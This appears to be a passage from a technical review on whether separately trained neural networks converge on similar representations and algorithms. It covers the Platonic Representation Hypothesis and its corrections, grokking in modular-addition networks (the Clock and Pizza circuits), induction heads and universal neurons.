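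As a partial check, "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" derived an arrangement of colors from how often pixel colors occur near each other in photographs. Arrangements from language models trained only on text were roughly similar, and both resembled the arrangement of colors in human perception.

### Where the hypothesis should fail

Real observations rarely meet the one-to-one condition. Many different photographs fit the sentence "a dog is running", and no sentence captures everything in a photograph. Huh and colleagues give the examples of a total solar eclipse, which words may not fully describe, and a belief in free speech, which is easy to write down but hard to photograph. They suggest that the information shared by two models' inputs, and the capacity of each model, limit how similar the models can become.

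"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also limits its claim to systems that perform well on many tasks. A system that only predicts protein structures or only keeps a car in its lane may do better with shortcuts, including representations "detached from reality". A shortcut works on the training task but may fail elsewhere, so this exception covers many of the cases in which a mechanism swap would matter. Fine-tuning often makes a general model more specialized, so the drop in CLIP's alignment after fine-tuning is consistent with the exception. However, a lower alignment score doesn't show that the model learned a shortcut.

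Robotics had not shown the same convergence when Huh and colleagues wrote, partly because data from physical robots are expensive to collect. The researchers also acknowledged that AI developers often want their systems to resemble humans and choose designs that suit the available hardware. These choices could make models more alike.

### Correcting for width and depth

Gröger and colleagues show that width and depth can each raise similarity scores without any real increase in similarity, and better models are usually wider and deeper. Width raises the chance level of CKA, as the calculation above illustrates, and it also inflates the score when two representations do share a signal. In an example with a true CKA of 0.25, the measured score on a fixed number of inputs approaches 1 as the representations become wider.

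Researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper models, which have more pairs, have more chances of a high score. Models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 such pairs, and the highest of 768 scores produced by chance is usually well above a typical one.

The team's correction, which they call null calibration, estimates what the whole procedure would produce if the two models were unrelated. For language and vision models, it works as follows:

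1. Compute the similarity score for every pair of layers and record the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image is paired with a random caption. Use the same shuffle for all layers of the language model, then compute all the scores again and record the highest.
3. Repeat the shuffling a few hundred times.
4. Pool the original result with the shuffled ones and find the threshold τ at the 95th percentile.
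5. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), where T is the original result, or 0 if T is below the threshold.

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.2, and a perfect score remains 1. Shuffling preserves the width of each representation, the number of layers and the search for the best match, so it accounts for all three. It assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so if they come in groups, such as several photographs of one object, researchers have to shuffle in a way that preserves the groups.

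Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to the Wikipedia data, comparing each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models (204 pairs). The table gives the correlation between the language models' performance ranking and their similarity to the vision models.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | similarities between all inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
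| Unbiased CKA | the same, with a built-in correction for sample size | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | positions of all inputs after the best rotation (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors, k = 10 | which 10 inputs are closest | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors, k = 100 | which 100 inputs are closest | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After correction, the rise in similarity with model size largely disappeared for global measures such as CKA but hardly changed for shared neighbors. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance would explain on both CKA and the neighbor score.

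Gröger and colleagues also tested a version of CKA that responds only to the exact distances between very close inputs. After correction, most pairs of models showed no significant similarity on this measure. The models matched in which inputs they placed close together, but not in how close. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge on shared local neighborhoods. They regard it as a weaker form of the Platonic hypothesis, since two representations with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighborhoods.

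The correction leaves the main measurement in the original paper nearly intact, because Huh and colleagues relied on shared neighbors. But it undermines the inference that models are approaching one common geometry. If a network reorganizes during training, the remaining evidence for shared neighbors would make it easier to predict which inputs the network will place near each other than how far apart it will place them.

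### Are only local relationships shared?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once when they compared the neighbor score with CKA. The neighbor score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. Either difference could explain the contrast in results.

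To separate the two, You and colleagues built a global measure that ignores distances. They connected all the inputs in each representation with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree. A tree connecting n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two trees have in common. After the same permutation correction, this score also rose with model size. Its rank correlation with the neighbor score was 0.968 across the 204 pairs of models.

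However, the two measures overlap by construction, so some of the correlation was to be expected. Barring ties, the tree includes the link between each input and its nearest neighbor, and these links make up more than half of the tree. The result extends the evidence beyond separate neighborhoods, but it supports agreement on large-scale structure less strongly than the word "global" suggests.

You and colleagues then required distances to match too. They weighted each shared link by exp(−|log a − log b|/τ), where a and b are its lengths in the two representations after rescaling. Here τ is the tolerance for disagreement, not the threshold in null calibration. With τ = 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other counts for about 0.39 of a full match.

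| Tolerance τ | Share of the local score that remains | Share of the global score that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores had to fall as the test became stricter, as You and colleagues acknowledge. The advantage of larger models also shrank, at both the local and the global scale, which is more informative. The team found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and text models. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, and much less on the distances between those inputs.

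### Shared attributes and rare inputs

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) proposes an explanation for this pattern. In its statistical model, each object has a small number of attributes, and a network represents the object by adding up one direction for each attribute. The attributes belong to the object, so they are the same for every network, but the directions, the weight given to each attribute and the random error differ between networks. Two objects that share many attributes are therefore close together in any good network, though the exact distances depend on how the network weights each attribute.

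To test this, the team trained sparse autoencoders, which break a representation into a small number of active features. They compared 30 representations from text, image and combined image-text models. The sparse features usually matched better across models than the original representations did, especially between images and text. The exceptions were mostly pairs of the same modality. Sparse autoencoders have known flaws, including features that mix several concepts, so their features only approximate the attributes in the theory.

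Bangachev and colleagues also doubt that pointwise mutual information explains the convergence, because the table of co-occurrences may differ between datasets and modalities. The table covers billions of items, and representations with at most a few thousand numbers could match it only if it had a very simple structure, for which they know of no evidence. They also find it unclear why models trained in other ways, including most language models, should learn this table.

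Their word-frequency experiment comes closest to testing unfamiliar inputs. They ranked common English words by frequency and compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, on successive groups of 500 words. Alignment fell as the words became rarer, by an amount roughly proportional to 1/√frequency. Estimation error usually depends on sample size in the same way, so a word that is 100 times rarer would have about 10 times the error. The trend persisted when they used only words that every model treats as a single token, or only words of one part of speech.

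Rare words are still part of the training data, so this test covers less familiar inputs, not off-distribution ones. It does show that a score computed on common inputs can overstate agreement on rare ones. Bangachev and colleagues consider it implausible that models would align on inputs far outside their training distribution, but did not test this. Their largest models had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading language models.

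### Whether similar representations represent the same thing

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object to inferring a shared picture of reality from similar representations. They draw on what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state becomes active both when a system sees a dog and when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs, with the horse as an error, or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light". A record of when the state is active doesn't determine which description is correct.

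Similarity scores are based on records of this kind. Two networks trained on the colored shapes could arrange all the training objects identically even if one used color and the other used shape.

Landau and Keren look for an answer in theories that tie content to function. In these theories, what a state represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it and how that use contributes to success or failure. They note that the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that learning and design can produce such functions, so a network would not need an evolutionary history to have genuine representations. They recommend studying what a network's components do in particular tasks instead of comparing activations in the abstract.

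Landau and Keren also cite the results of Gröger and colleagues as a practical example of their concern, because some apparent alignment turned out to be an artifact of scale. The example only partly supports them, since agreement on neighbors remained after the correction. Their main objection doesn't depend on this example, because even a perfect alignment score would leave open what the shared states represent. A defender of Huh and colleagues can still make the more modest claim that models learn similar statistical structure, which Landau and Keren accept as a possible reading. To predict behavior, we can often set aside the philosophical question of content and test inputs on which the candidate descriptions differ, such as objects with swapped colors.

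### From one dataset to another

A similarity score measures how similar two models are on a particular set of inputs. If those inputs are a random sample from some distribution, the score is also evidence about other inputs from that distribution. The score places no limit on how much the models differ on inputs outside that distribution.

In the two-weight model, changing the input distribution can halve CKA. The weights (1, 1) and (2, 0) give the predictions x1 + x2 and 2·x1, and each prediction is a one-number representation. On training inputs, where x1 = x2, the two representations are identical, so CKA is 1. If x1 and x2 are instead independent, with mean zero and equal variance, CKA is 0.5, because for one-number representations it is the squared correlation.

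Averages can also hide disagreement on rare inputs. If 10 of 1,000 inputs have completely different neighbors in two models, those inputs directly lower the neighbor score by only 0.01. Two models' later layers may also use identical representations differently. Stitching tests this more directly than CKA or the neighbor score, but only on the inputs and task the researchers chose, and its trained adapter may correct a mismatch that would affect the original networks.

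Huh and colleagues give some evidence linking similarity on one dataset to performance on another. Vision models that aligned more closely with each other on photographs of places also did better on the 19 VTAB tasks. Language models that aligned more closely with a vision model on Wikipedia captions also scored higher on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, and on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

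These correlations are with accuracy rather than with agreement between models. Two models that each answer 80% of questions correctly may both be right on as few as 60% of them. The VTAB tests also trained a new classifier for each task, so they measured how useful a representation is after further training rather than what the original network would have answered. Researchers have to measure alignment on unfamiliar inputs to find out whether it persists there, as a later comparison of 59 models of molecules and materials did. Researchers have separately tested whether similarity scores predict off-distribution accuracy, using fine-tuned copies of BERT.

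## Small networks that learn modular addition and group multiplication

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock face, where ten plus three is one. With a modulus of 113 there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so researchers can check a network's answer to every one. The networks are also small enough for researchers to work out the learned algorithm from the weights. They can then compare the algorithms directly instead of relying on similarity scores for a sample of inputs.

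### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113 places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotating. The same steps work for smaller numbers. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, where the answer is 1, they are:

1. Turn each number n into the point on a circle at angle 2πn/7, described by its cosine and sine. For 3 these are −0.90 and 0.43, and for 5 they are −0.22 and −0.97.
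2. Combine the two points with the identities cos(x + y) = cos x·cos y − sin x·sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x·cos y + cos x·sin y. The result is 0.62 and 0.78, which is the point for 8 and also the point for 1.
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(2π(8 − c)/7). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when 8 − c is a multiple of 7, which happens only at c = 1.

The numbers can also go around the circle in larger steps. At frequency 2, each number n is at twice its former angle, and the score becomes cos(2π·2(8 − c)/7).

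| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum of all three | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Every frequency gives the correct answer the highest score, so networks trained from different seeds can use different frequencies and still agree on every sum. Their scores differ only for the wrong answers. Combining frequencies increases the correct answer's lead over the next-highest score, from 0.38 with one frequency to 3.5 with three.

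With a modulus of 113, a single frequency barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, a wrong answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct one. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores clearly separates the answers. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in its output scores. When the researchers removed these frequencies from the output, the network did no better than chance. Removing everything else instead reduced its test error by 70%.

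### From memorizing to adding

The network developed this algorithm during training. Nanda and colleagues trained it on a random 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. This delayed rise is the standard example of grokking.

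The team used two measures to track what happened in between. Restricted loss is the network's error when only the final frequencies remain in its output, and it falls as the trigonometric algorithm forms. Excluded loss is the error on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, and it rises as the network comes to rely on them for its training answers. These measures divide the run into three phases.

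| Phase | Epochs | Inside the network | Visible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | The network stores the training answers and does not use the final frequencies | Training error falls, test error stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | The training answers increasingly come from the trigonometric algorithm, and the weights shrink | Both stay flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The stored answers disappear, and the weights shrink sharply | Test error drops |

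Grokking therefore replaces a table of stored answers with a method for adding. The two agree on the training pairs but disagree on most of the others. The network took 8,000 epochs to change from one to the other, and the change was not visible in its training error or its test error.

Weight decay drives the change, much as it moved the two-weight model along its line of perfect fits. Nanda and colleagues speculate that memorizing requires larger weights with every added training pair, while the algorithm requires weights of the same size however many pairs there are. Given enough pairs, the algorithm fits the data with smaller weights, so decay favors it. In their experiments, networks grokked more slowly with less weight decay and never grokked without any regularization. Replacing weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, still produced grokking, but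 replacing it with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not.

### Whether every run ends in the same place

The team repeated the main experiment with four more seeds. All five runs finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, took different amounts of time over the later phases, and ended with the trigonometric algorithm. The four new networks used these frequencies:

- 2, 9, 19 and 31
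- 40, 44 and 53
- 31, 45, 49 and 52
- 17, 32, 42 and 51

Counting the main network, there are five networks, and no frequency appears in more than two of them. Someone who had studied four of them could have predicted the fifth network's algorithm but not its frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues also varied the depth of the network, the modulus and the amount of training data. Every network that generalized correctly after training with weight decay used some version of the algorithm. Networks trained on only 10% or 20% of the pairs were still memorizing after 40,000 epochs, while those trained on 60% or more generalized at once. At a modulus of 53, networks never generalized under the original weight decay but grokked when it was five times as strong.

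So the amount of data and the strength of the weight decay, rather than the seed, determined which mechanism the network ended up using. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of neural networks, credits Varma and colleagues (2023) with explaining grokking as a competition between two circuits that differ in efficiency under weight decay. From this explanation they predicted, and then observed, "ungrokking", in which a network that had generalized goes back to memorizing, and "semi-grokking", in which a network generalizes only partly.

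This case supports the argument from convergence, provided the training conditions stay the same. Runs with the same data and weight decay all switch from the same initial mechanism to the same better one. If the data changes partway through training, earlier runs may no longer be a reliable guide to the outcome.

### Groups other than modular addition

Five seeds on one task are a small sample, and modular addition might be special. It is one example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, in which every combination can be undone. Another example is S5, the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where combining two reorderings means carrying out one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups:

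- addition modulo 113 and modulo 118
- the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides
- the reorderings of five objects and of six objects
- the reorderings of five objects that take an even number of swaps

For each group, they trained a transformer and a simple network with one hidden layer, using four seeds for each. They also trained the simple network on S5 with 50 seeds.

They proposed an algorithm that works for every finite group. It needs a way to assign a matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that multiplying matrices mirrors combining elements: ρ(a)·ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation. Here it will be a "matrix representation", to keep it apart from a network's activations. The algorithm looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

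trace of ρ(a)·ρ(b)·ρ(c⁻¹),

where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If c is the correct answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the highest possible trace. In modular addition the matrices are rotations of the plane and the trace is 2·cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n), where k is the frequency and n the modulus. The trigonometric algorithm is therefore a special case, with one matrix representation for each frequency.

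Chughtai and colleagues found evidence of this algorithm in all seven groups and both kinds of network, but the matrix representations that a network used varied with the seed. The group S5 has six basic representations, not counting a trivial one that assigns the number 1 to everything. Over the 50 seeds, most networks used two representations, and some used more. The most common combination was the "sign" representation, whose matrices have one row, and the "standard" representation, whose matrices have four. Networks learned the other four-row representation and the two five-row ones less often, and never learned the six-row one.

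The order in which networks learned representations varied too, but they consistently learned the sign representation early. It records only whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, so it narrows 120 possible answers to 60. In the run that the team examined most closely, the network learned the sign representation around epoch 250 and the standard representation around epoch 50,000.

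The researchers had expected networks to learn the simplest matrix representations that solve the task, but found only a loose tendency to do so. Networks often learned larger matrices than they needed. They also learned the standard representation more often than the other representation with four-row matrices, although the other performs better for the same total weight size. This counts against a simple version of the idea that networks trained from different seeds learn the same solution because training finds the most efficient one. In these experiments, a preference for small weights narrowed the family of solutions but did not determine which one each network learned.

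### Clock and Pizza

This evidence for a common solution rests on the assumptions that the researchers identified the algorithm correctly and that similar designs would not learn a different one. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, questioned the second assumption. They trained networks to add modulo 59. In an ordinary transformer they found the trigonometric algorithm, which they call the Clock. They then fixed the transformer's attention, which sets how much information each position takes from the others, at a constant value. The resulting network still answered every question correctly but seemed to use a different method, which they call the Pizza.

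Both methods begin by placing the numbers on a circle. The Clock adds the two angles, which requires multiplying one input by the other. The Pizza takes the midpoint of the two points. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the center, so a network can find the sum by identifying which pair of opposite slices of the circle contains the midpoint. This requires only absolute values, which ordinary layers of neurons compute easily.

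The midpoint lies closer to the center when the two numbers are farther apart on the circle, and the scores shrink with it. For a modulus of 7 and frequency 1, the Pizza's score is

|cos(π(a − b)/7)| · cos(2π(a + b − c)/7).

The second factor is the Clock's score. Both 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 make 8, so the Clock gives the correct answer the same lead of 0.38 both times. The Pizza's lead is 0.23 for 3 + 5 and only 0.08 for 2 + 6. On a twelve-hour clock face, the Pizza method can fail completely. 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, as do 2 and 8, so both pairs have the same midpoint, the center, even though their sums differ.

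Networks compensate for this weakness by using several circles at once. The Pizza and Clock networks gave the same answer to every possible question until Zhong and colleagues removed some of the circles. With one circle left, the Pizza network answered 32.8% of questions correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between the two numbers. With three circles left, it answered 91.4% correctly, while the Clock network still answered every question correctly.

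The team also built intermediate designs, using a setting that ranges from 0 (constant attention) to 1 (ordinary attention). As they raised it, trained networks changed from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp boundary. The boundary lay at a higher setting in wider networks, so widening a network could change the algorithm it learned, even with everything else kept the same. All the networks in this comparison had perfect validation accuracy, so accuracy could not be used to tell which algorithm a network had learned.

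Many networks fitted neither description. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles by the team's criterion, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The criterion was strict, so some of the rest may have had nearly circular arrangements. But others arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted curve in three dimensions, and the team did not analyze those networks, leaving that for later work.

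### The coset dispute

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) also challenged the proposed algorithm for groups in general. It examined networks trained on permutations under the same conditions that Chughtai and colleagues had used, and argued that the networks test which cosets the answer belongs to rather than multiplying matrices.

A coset is a set made by shifting all the elements of a smaller group within a larger one by the same element. In addition modulo 6, shifting {0, 3} gives the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. Among the 120 reorderings of five objects, the 24 that move the first object to second place form a coset. If one reordering moves the first object to fourth place, and the next moves whatever is in fourth place to second place, their combination must be one of those 24. A few such tests are enough to identify the combined reordering.

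Two teams could interpret the same kind of network so differently because finding a result in a hidden layer doesn't establish how the network computed it. Chughtai and colleagues recovered the product matrix ρ(ab) from the hidden neurons and showed that removing it ruined performance. This is good evidence that the network uses the product, but weaker evidence that it computes the product by multiplying matrices. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later proposed another explanation, which they call the ρ-set circuit, in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024).

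If researchers can misidentify the algorithm in networks this small, a report that many networks share an algorithm may only mean that those networks all pass the same tests.

### One algorithm behind the variants?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits are versions of one procedure. That procedure resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to find a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder places the number in a coset, and the two cosets share only one member in that range.

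The theorem needs a modulus with suitable factors, but 59 and 113 are prime, so McCracken and colleagues introduced approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. In the table for 3 + 5 modulo 7, the answers with positive scores form three such sets: 0, 1 and 2 at frequency 1; 1, 4 and 5 at frequency 2; and 1, 3 and 6 at frequency 3. Only 1 belongs to all three sets. In the proposed algorithm, a network uses a handful of frequencies, and for each one it has neurons that activate only when the answer lies in a particular approximate coset.

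The team also proved that the number of frequencies this takes grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, assuming each neuron follows a wave of a single frequency. For a modulus of 113, their formula gives at least a 50% chance that four random frequencies put the correct answer ahead of every other answer by more than 0.4. That fits the three to five frequencies in the main experiments of Nanda and colleagues.

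McCracken and colleagues tested addition broadly, training simple networks and both kinds of transformer with one to four layers and many moduli and settings. Simple waves described the first-layer neurons well, and in a large share of the networks, replacing neurons with the fitted waves didn't reduce accuracy at all. The number of frequencies grew about as fast as the theorem predicts. The exception was simple one-layer networks that received each number as a separate input, with no learned embedding (a vector of learned numbers for each input). These networks used nearly every available frequency, and the team doesn't know why.

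The claim is still a conjecture for groups in general. McCracken and colleagues trained networks only on addition, relied on work by Stander and colleagues for permutations, and acknowledge that they did not examine the many groups in between.

Their claim is also broad because it leaves out detail. They compare their algorithm to a general recipe that programmers can implement in different ways, and they count the Clock and the Pizza as two implementations. The recipe is informative, since a network that stored its answers would not fit it. But no one could predict from the recipe that a Pizza network gives its least confident answers when adding numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

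A later paper with several of the same authors, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, goes further and argues that Clock and Pizza networks hardly differ. The team grouped the neurons in hundreds of trained networks by frequency and examined each group as a whole. The networks included one Clock and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in a group's activity, and the inputs formed the disc that the Pizza algorithm predicts. Under the paper's assumptions about the neurons, the Clock's arrangement cannot arise in that layer.

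Small but statistically significant differences remained. Networks that received the two numbers side by side, without adding their vectors first, arranged the inputs on a torus (the surface of a ring). The new paper counts the torus as part of the same family because flattening it in a certain way produces the disc. Zhong and colleagues had distinguished their two networks by how the output scores respond to the inputs, and the networks differed greatly on those measures. Similar activity in one layer does not rule out such a difference in the network as a whole. The new paper makes it less likely that the Clock and the Pizza are unrelated algorithms, but the two papers share authors and assumptions, so they aren't independent confirmation.

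Whether these networks converged therefore depends on how detailed the description is, and the detail needed depends on what the description is for. Knowing that a grokked network adds correctly is enough to predict its answers. Predicting which questions it will get wrong after damage requires knowing whether it behaves like a Clock or a Pizza, and editing one of its frequencies requires knowing which frequencies that particular seed produced.

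### Inputs outside the task

In all these experiments, the researchers randomly split a finite set of input pairs into training and test sets, so the test pairs were unseen but not off-distribution. Grokking changes a network's answers on the test pairs, because a network that has memorized the training pairs answers them differently from one that has learned to add. All networks that answer all 12,769 pairs correctly agree on every possible input to the task.

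A researcher could still test the networks off-distribution by feeding in something that isn't a number. Two idealized networks that add modulo 7 with the Clock algorithm, one using frequency 1 and the other frequency 2, give different answers when the first input is replaced by an equal blend of the vectors for 3 and 4. At frequency 1, the blend points halfway between 3 and 4, so adding 5 gives a tie between 1 and 2. At frequency 2, the numbers 3 and 4 lie on either side of 0, so the blend points exactly at 0 and adding 5 gives 5.

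These two networks use the same algorithm and give the same answers to all 49 questions in the task, but they give different answers for this input because they use different frequencies. The difference has no practical importance in modular addition, which never requires adding a blend of 3 and 4.

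## Features and attention circuits in separately trained language models

Researchers can test a modular addition network on every possible input, but they cannot do this with a language model, and nobody has worked out the full algorithm of a large one. Studies of language models therefore compare the networks' outputs or their parts, such as circuits, neurons and features. The formation of a circuit called the induction head is one of the clearest examples of a reorganization that recurs across models.

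### Induction heads

An attention head is a component of a transformer that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how an induction head works with a head in an earlier layer. Suppose the text so far is "apple river seven apple", with one token per word.

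1. The earlier head adds information about the previous token to each position. The position of "river" now records that "apple" came before it.
2. At the second "apple", the induction head looks for a position that records "apple" as the previous token, and finds "river".
3. The induction head copies "river" toward the output, so the model gives "river" a higher probability of coming next.

This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data.

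Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, across many model sizes. The models became much better at using context in the same period. The team measured this as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, which grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.

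The change didn't coincide with any scheduled adjustment to the training settings. One-layer models, which cannot pass information from one head to another, never went through it. When the researchers altered the design so that a single head could find a token by matching the one before it, one-layer models also improved abruptly, and deeper models improved earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their ability to learn from context. For large models the evidence is only correlational, and the team had as few as 15 snapshots per training run.

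The new circuit made the models better at completing the name "Dursley", which appears several times in the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. It also made them worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

This supports the claim that the result of a reorganization can be predictable. Someone who had watched a few of these models train could have predicted which circuit would form in the next one, and roughly when. The change is not strictly a mechanism swap, because the training loss falls visibly as the heads form. The models' own predictions also change, as "Mrs Potter" illustrates.

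### Induction without attention

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) looked for the same circuit in Mamba, a language model that has no attention heads. Mamba reads a text one token at a time and updates an internal state after each one. It also has a convolution layer, which mixes each token with the few before it.

Wang and colleagues found an induction circuit in Mamba with much the same structure as in transformers. But Mamba often writes information about a token into its state one position late, when it processes the next token. They call this the "Off-by-One" motif and trace it to the convolution layer. They found no such tendency in transformers.

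As with the networks that learned group multiplication, the models share an algorithm but implement it differently. Someone trying to edit what Mamba stores about a token would therefore often have to make the change one position later than expected.

### Neurons that recur across seeds

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) examines how many individual neurons have a counterpart in other networks. It compares five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. The models share a design and training data, which should favor agreement.

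The researchers recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in the first model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four models and averaged the four correlations. They then repeated the search with random mixtures of neurons instead of individual ones, to estimate how well a neuron would match if individual neurons had no special role. They counted a neuron as universal if its average correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5. For example, a neuron with an average of 0.75 and a baseline of 0.2 would qualify.

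In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons met the 0.5 threshold for being counted as universal, or a little over 1%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, one of a family of openly published language models, and about 4% in the small GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, but they did not have enough models to test this. They also acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary.

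A neuron with a close match in one of the other models usually had one in all of them. Many universal neurons had a clear role. Some responded to a single word, to words starting with a particular letter, or to places in Canada. Others acted on the output, for instance by making the model less likely to predict a year. These output neurons were also distributed very similarly across layers in all five models. Those that promote certain tokens became more common through the second half of the network, and those that suppress tokens became more common at the very end.

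A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked universal neurons during the training of five models. These neurons appeared early and grew in number, and more than 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints (saved copies of the model). Disabling them raised the models' loss significantly.

### How a larger overlap could stay hidden

Two networks can share many features even when few of their neurons match, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Suppose both networks represent French text, baseball, DNA and cooking, but combine them differently in their neurons. The first has one neuron for French and baseball and another for DNA and cooking. The second has one neuron for French and DNA and another for baseball and cooking.

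The networks share all four features, but if the features are independent and vary equally, each neuron's correlation with its best match is only 0.5. None would count as universal, because the correlation has to exceed the baseline by more than 0.5. If each neuron had three features and shared only one with its best match, the correlation would fall to about 0.33.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate such features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of the model under study. It turns a representation x into a much longer list of numbers f1, f2, and so on, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the representation as

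x ≈ f1·d1 + f2·d2 + … + constant,

where d1, d2 and the others are learned directions. Each entry in the list is meant to correspond to one feature. Wang and colleagues, for example, turned representations of 768 numbers into lists of 24,576 possible features.

### Comparing features across models

Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders on every layer of Pythia-160M and of a Mamba model of similar size. For each Pythia feature, they searched all layers of the Mamba model for the feature whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over a million tokens. They made the same comparison with a Pythia model trained from another seed, and with new autoencoders trained on the original Pythia model.

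| Pythia's features compared with | Average correlation with the best match |
|---|---|
| New autoencoders for the same model | 0.806 |
| A Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Randomly generated autoencoders | below 0.2 |

Neurons matched far less well, averaging 0.291 between Pythia and Mamba. This supports the idea that comparing neurons misses much of what the models share.

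Only the autoencoders differ in the first row, so its score is the highest one could expect even from identical networks. Changing the model's seed lowers the average by about 0.08, and changing the architecture lowers it by another 0.04. Most of the gap between 0.681 and a perfect score therefore comes from the autoencoders. The search was lenient, however, because several Pythia features could share the same match, and Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, which gave each Pythia feature more possible matches.

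Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether matching features are also arranged the same way. They paired features that respond to the same tokens, then used two measures to compare the learned directions of the paired features. One was a form of canonical correlation, and the other compared the distances between features.

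The canonical correlation between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one in its larger relative, Gemma-2-9B, was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. The score for distances was only 0.195, though random pairings scored below 0.001. Retests of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis similarly found that models agree more on which inputs are related than on the distances between them.

These scores cover only selected feature pairs. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing, pairs whose most activating tokens had no keyword in common, and cases in which several features had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained. Removing the punctuation pairs raised the scores considerably. In a comparison of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, only 7% of pairs remained, and their canonical correlation was 0.3. Each comparison also used closely related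 models with the same tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), so the results provide little evidence about models from different developers.

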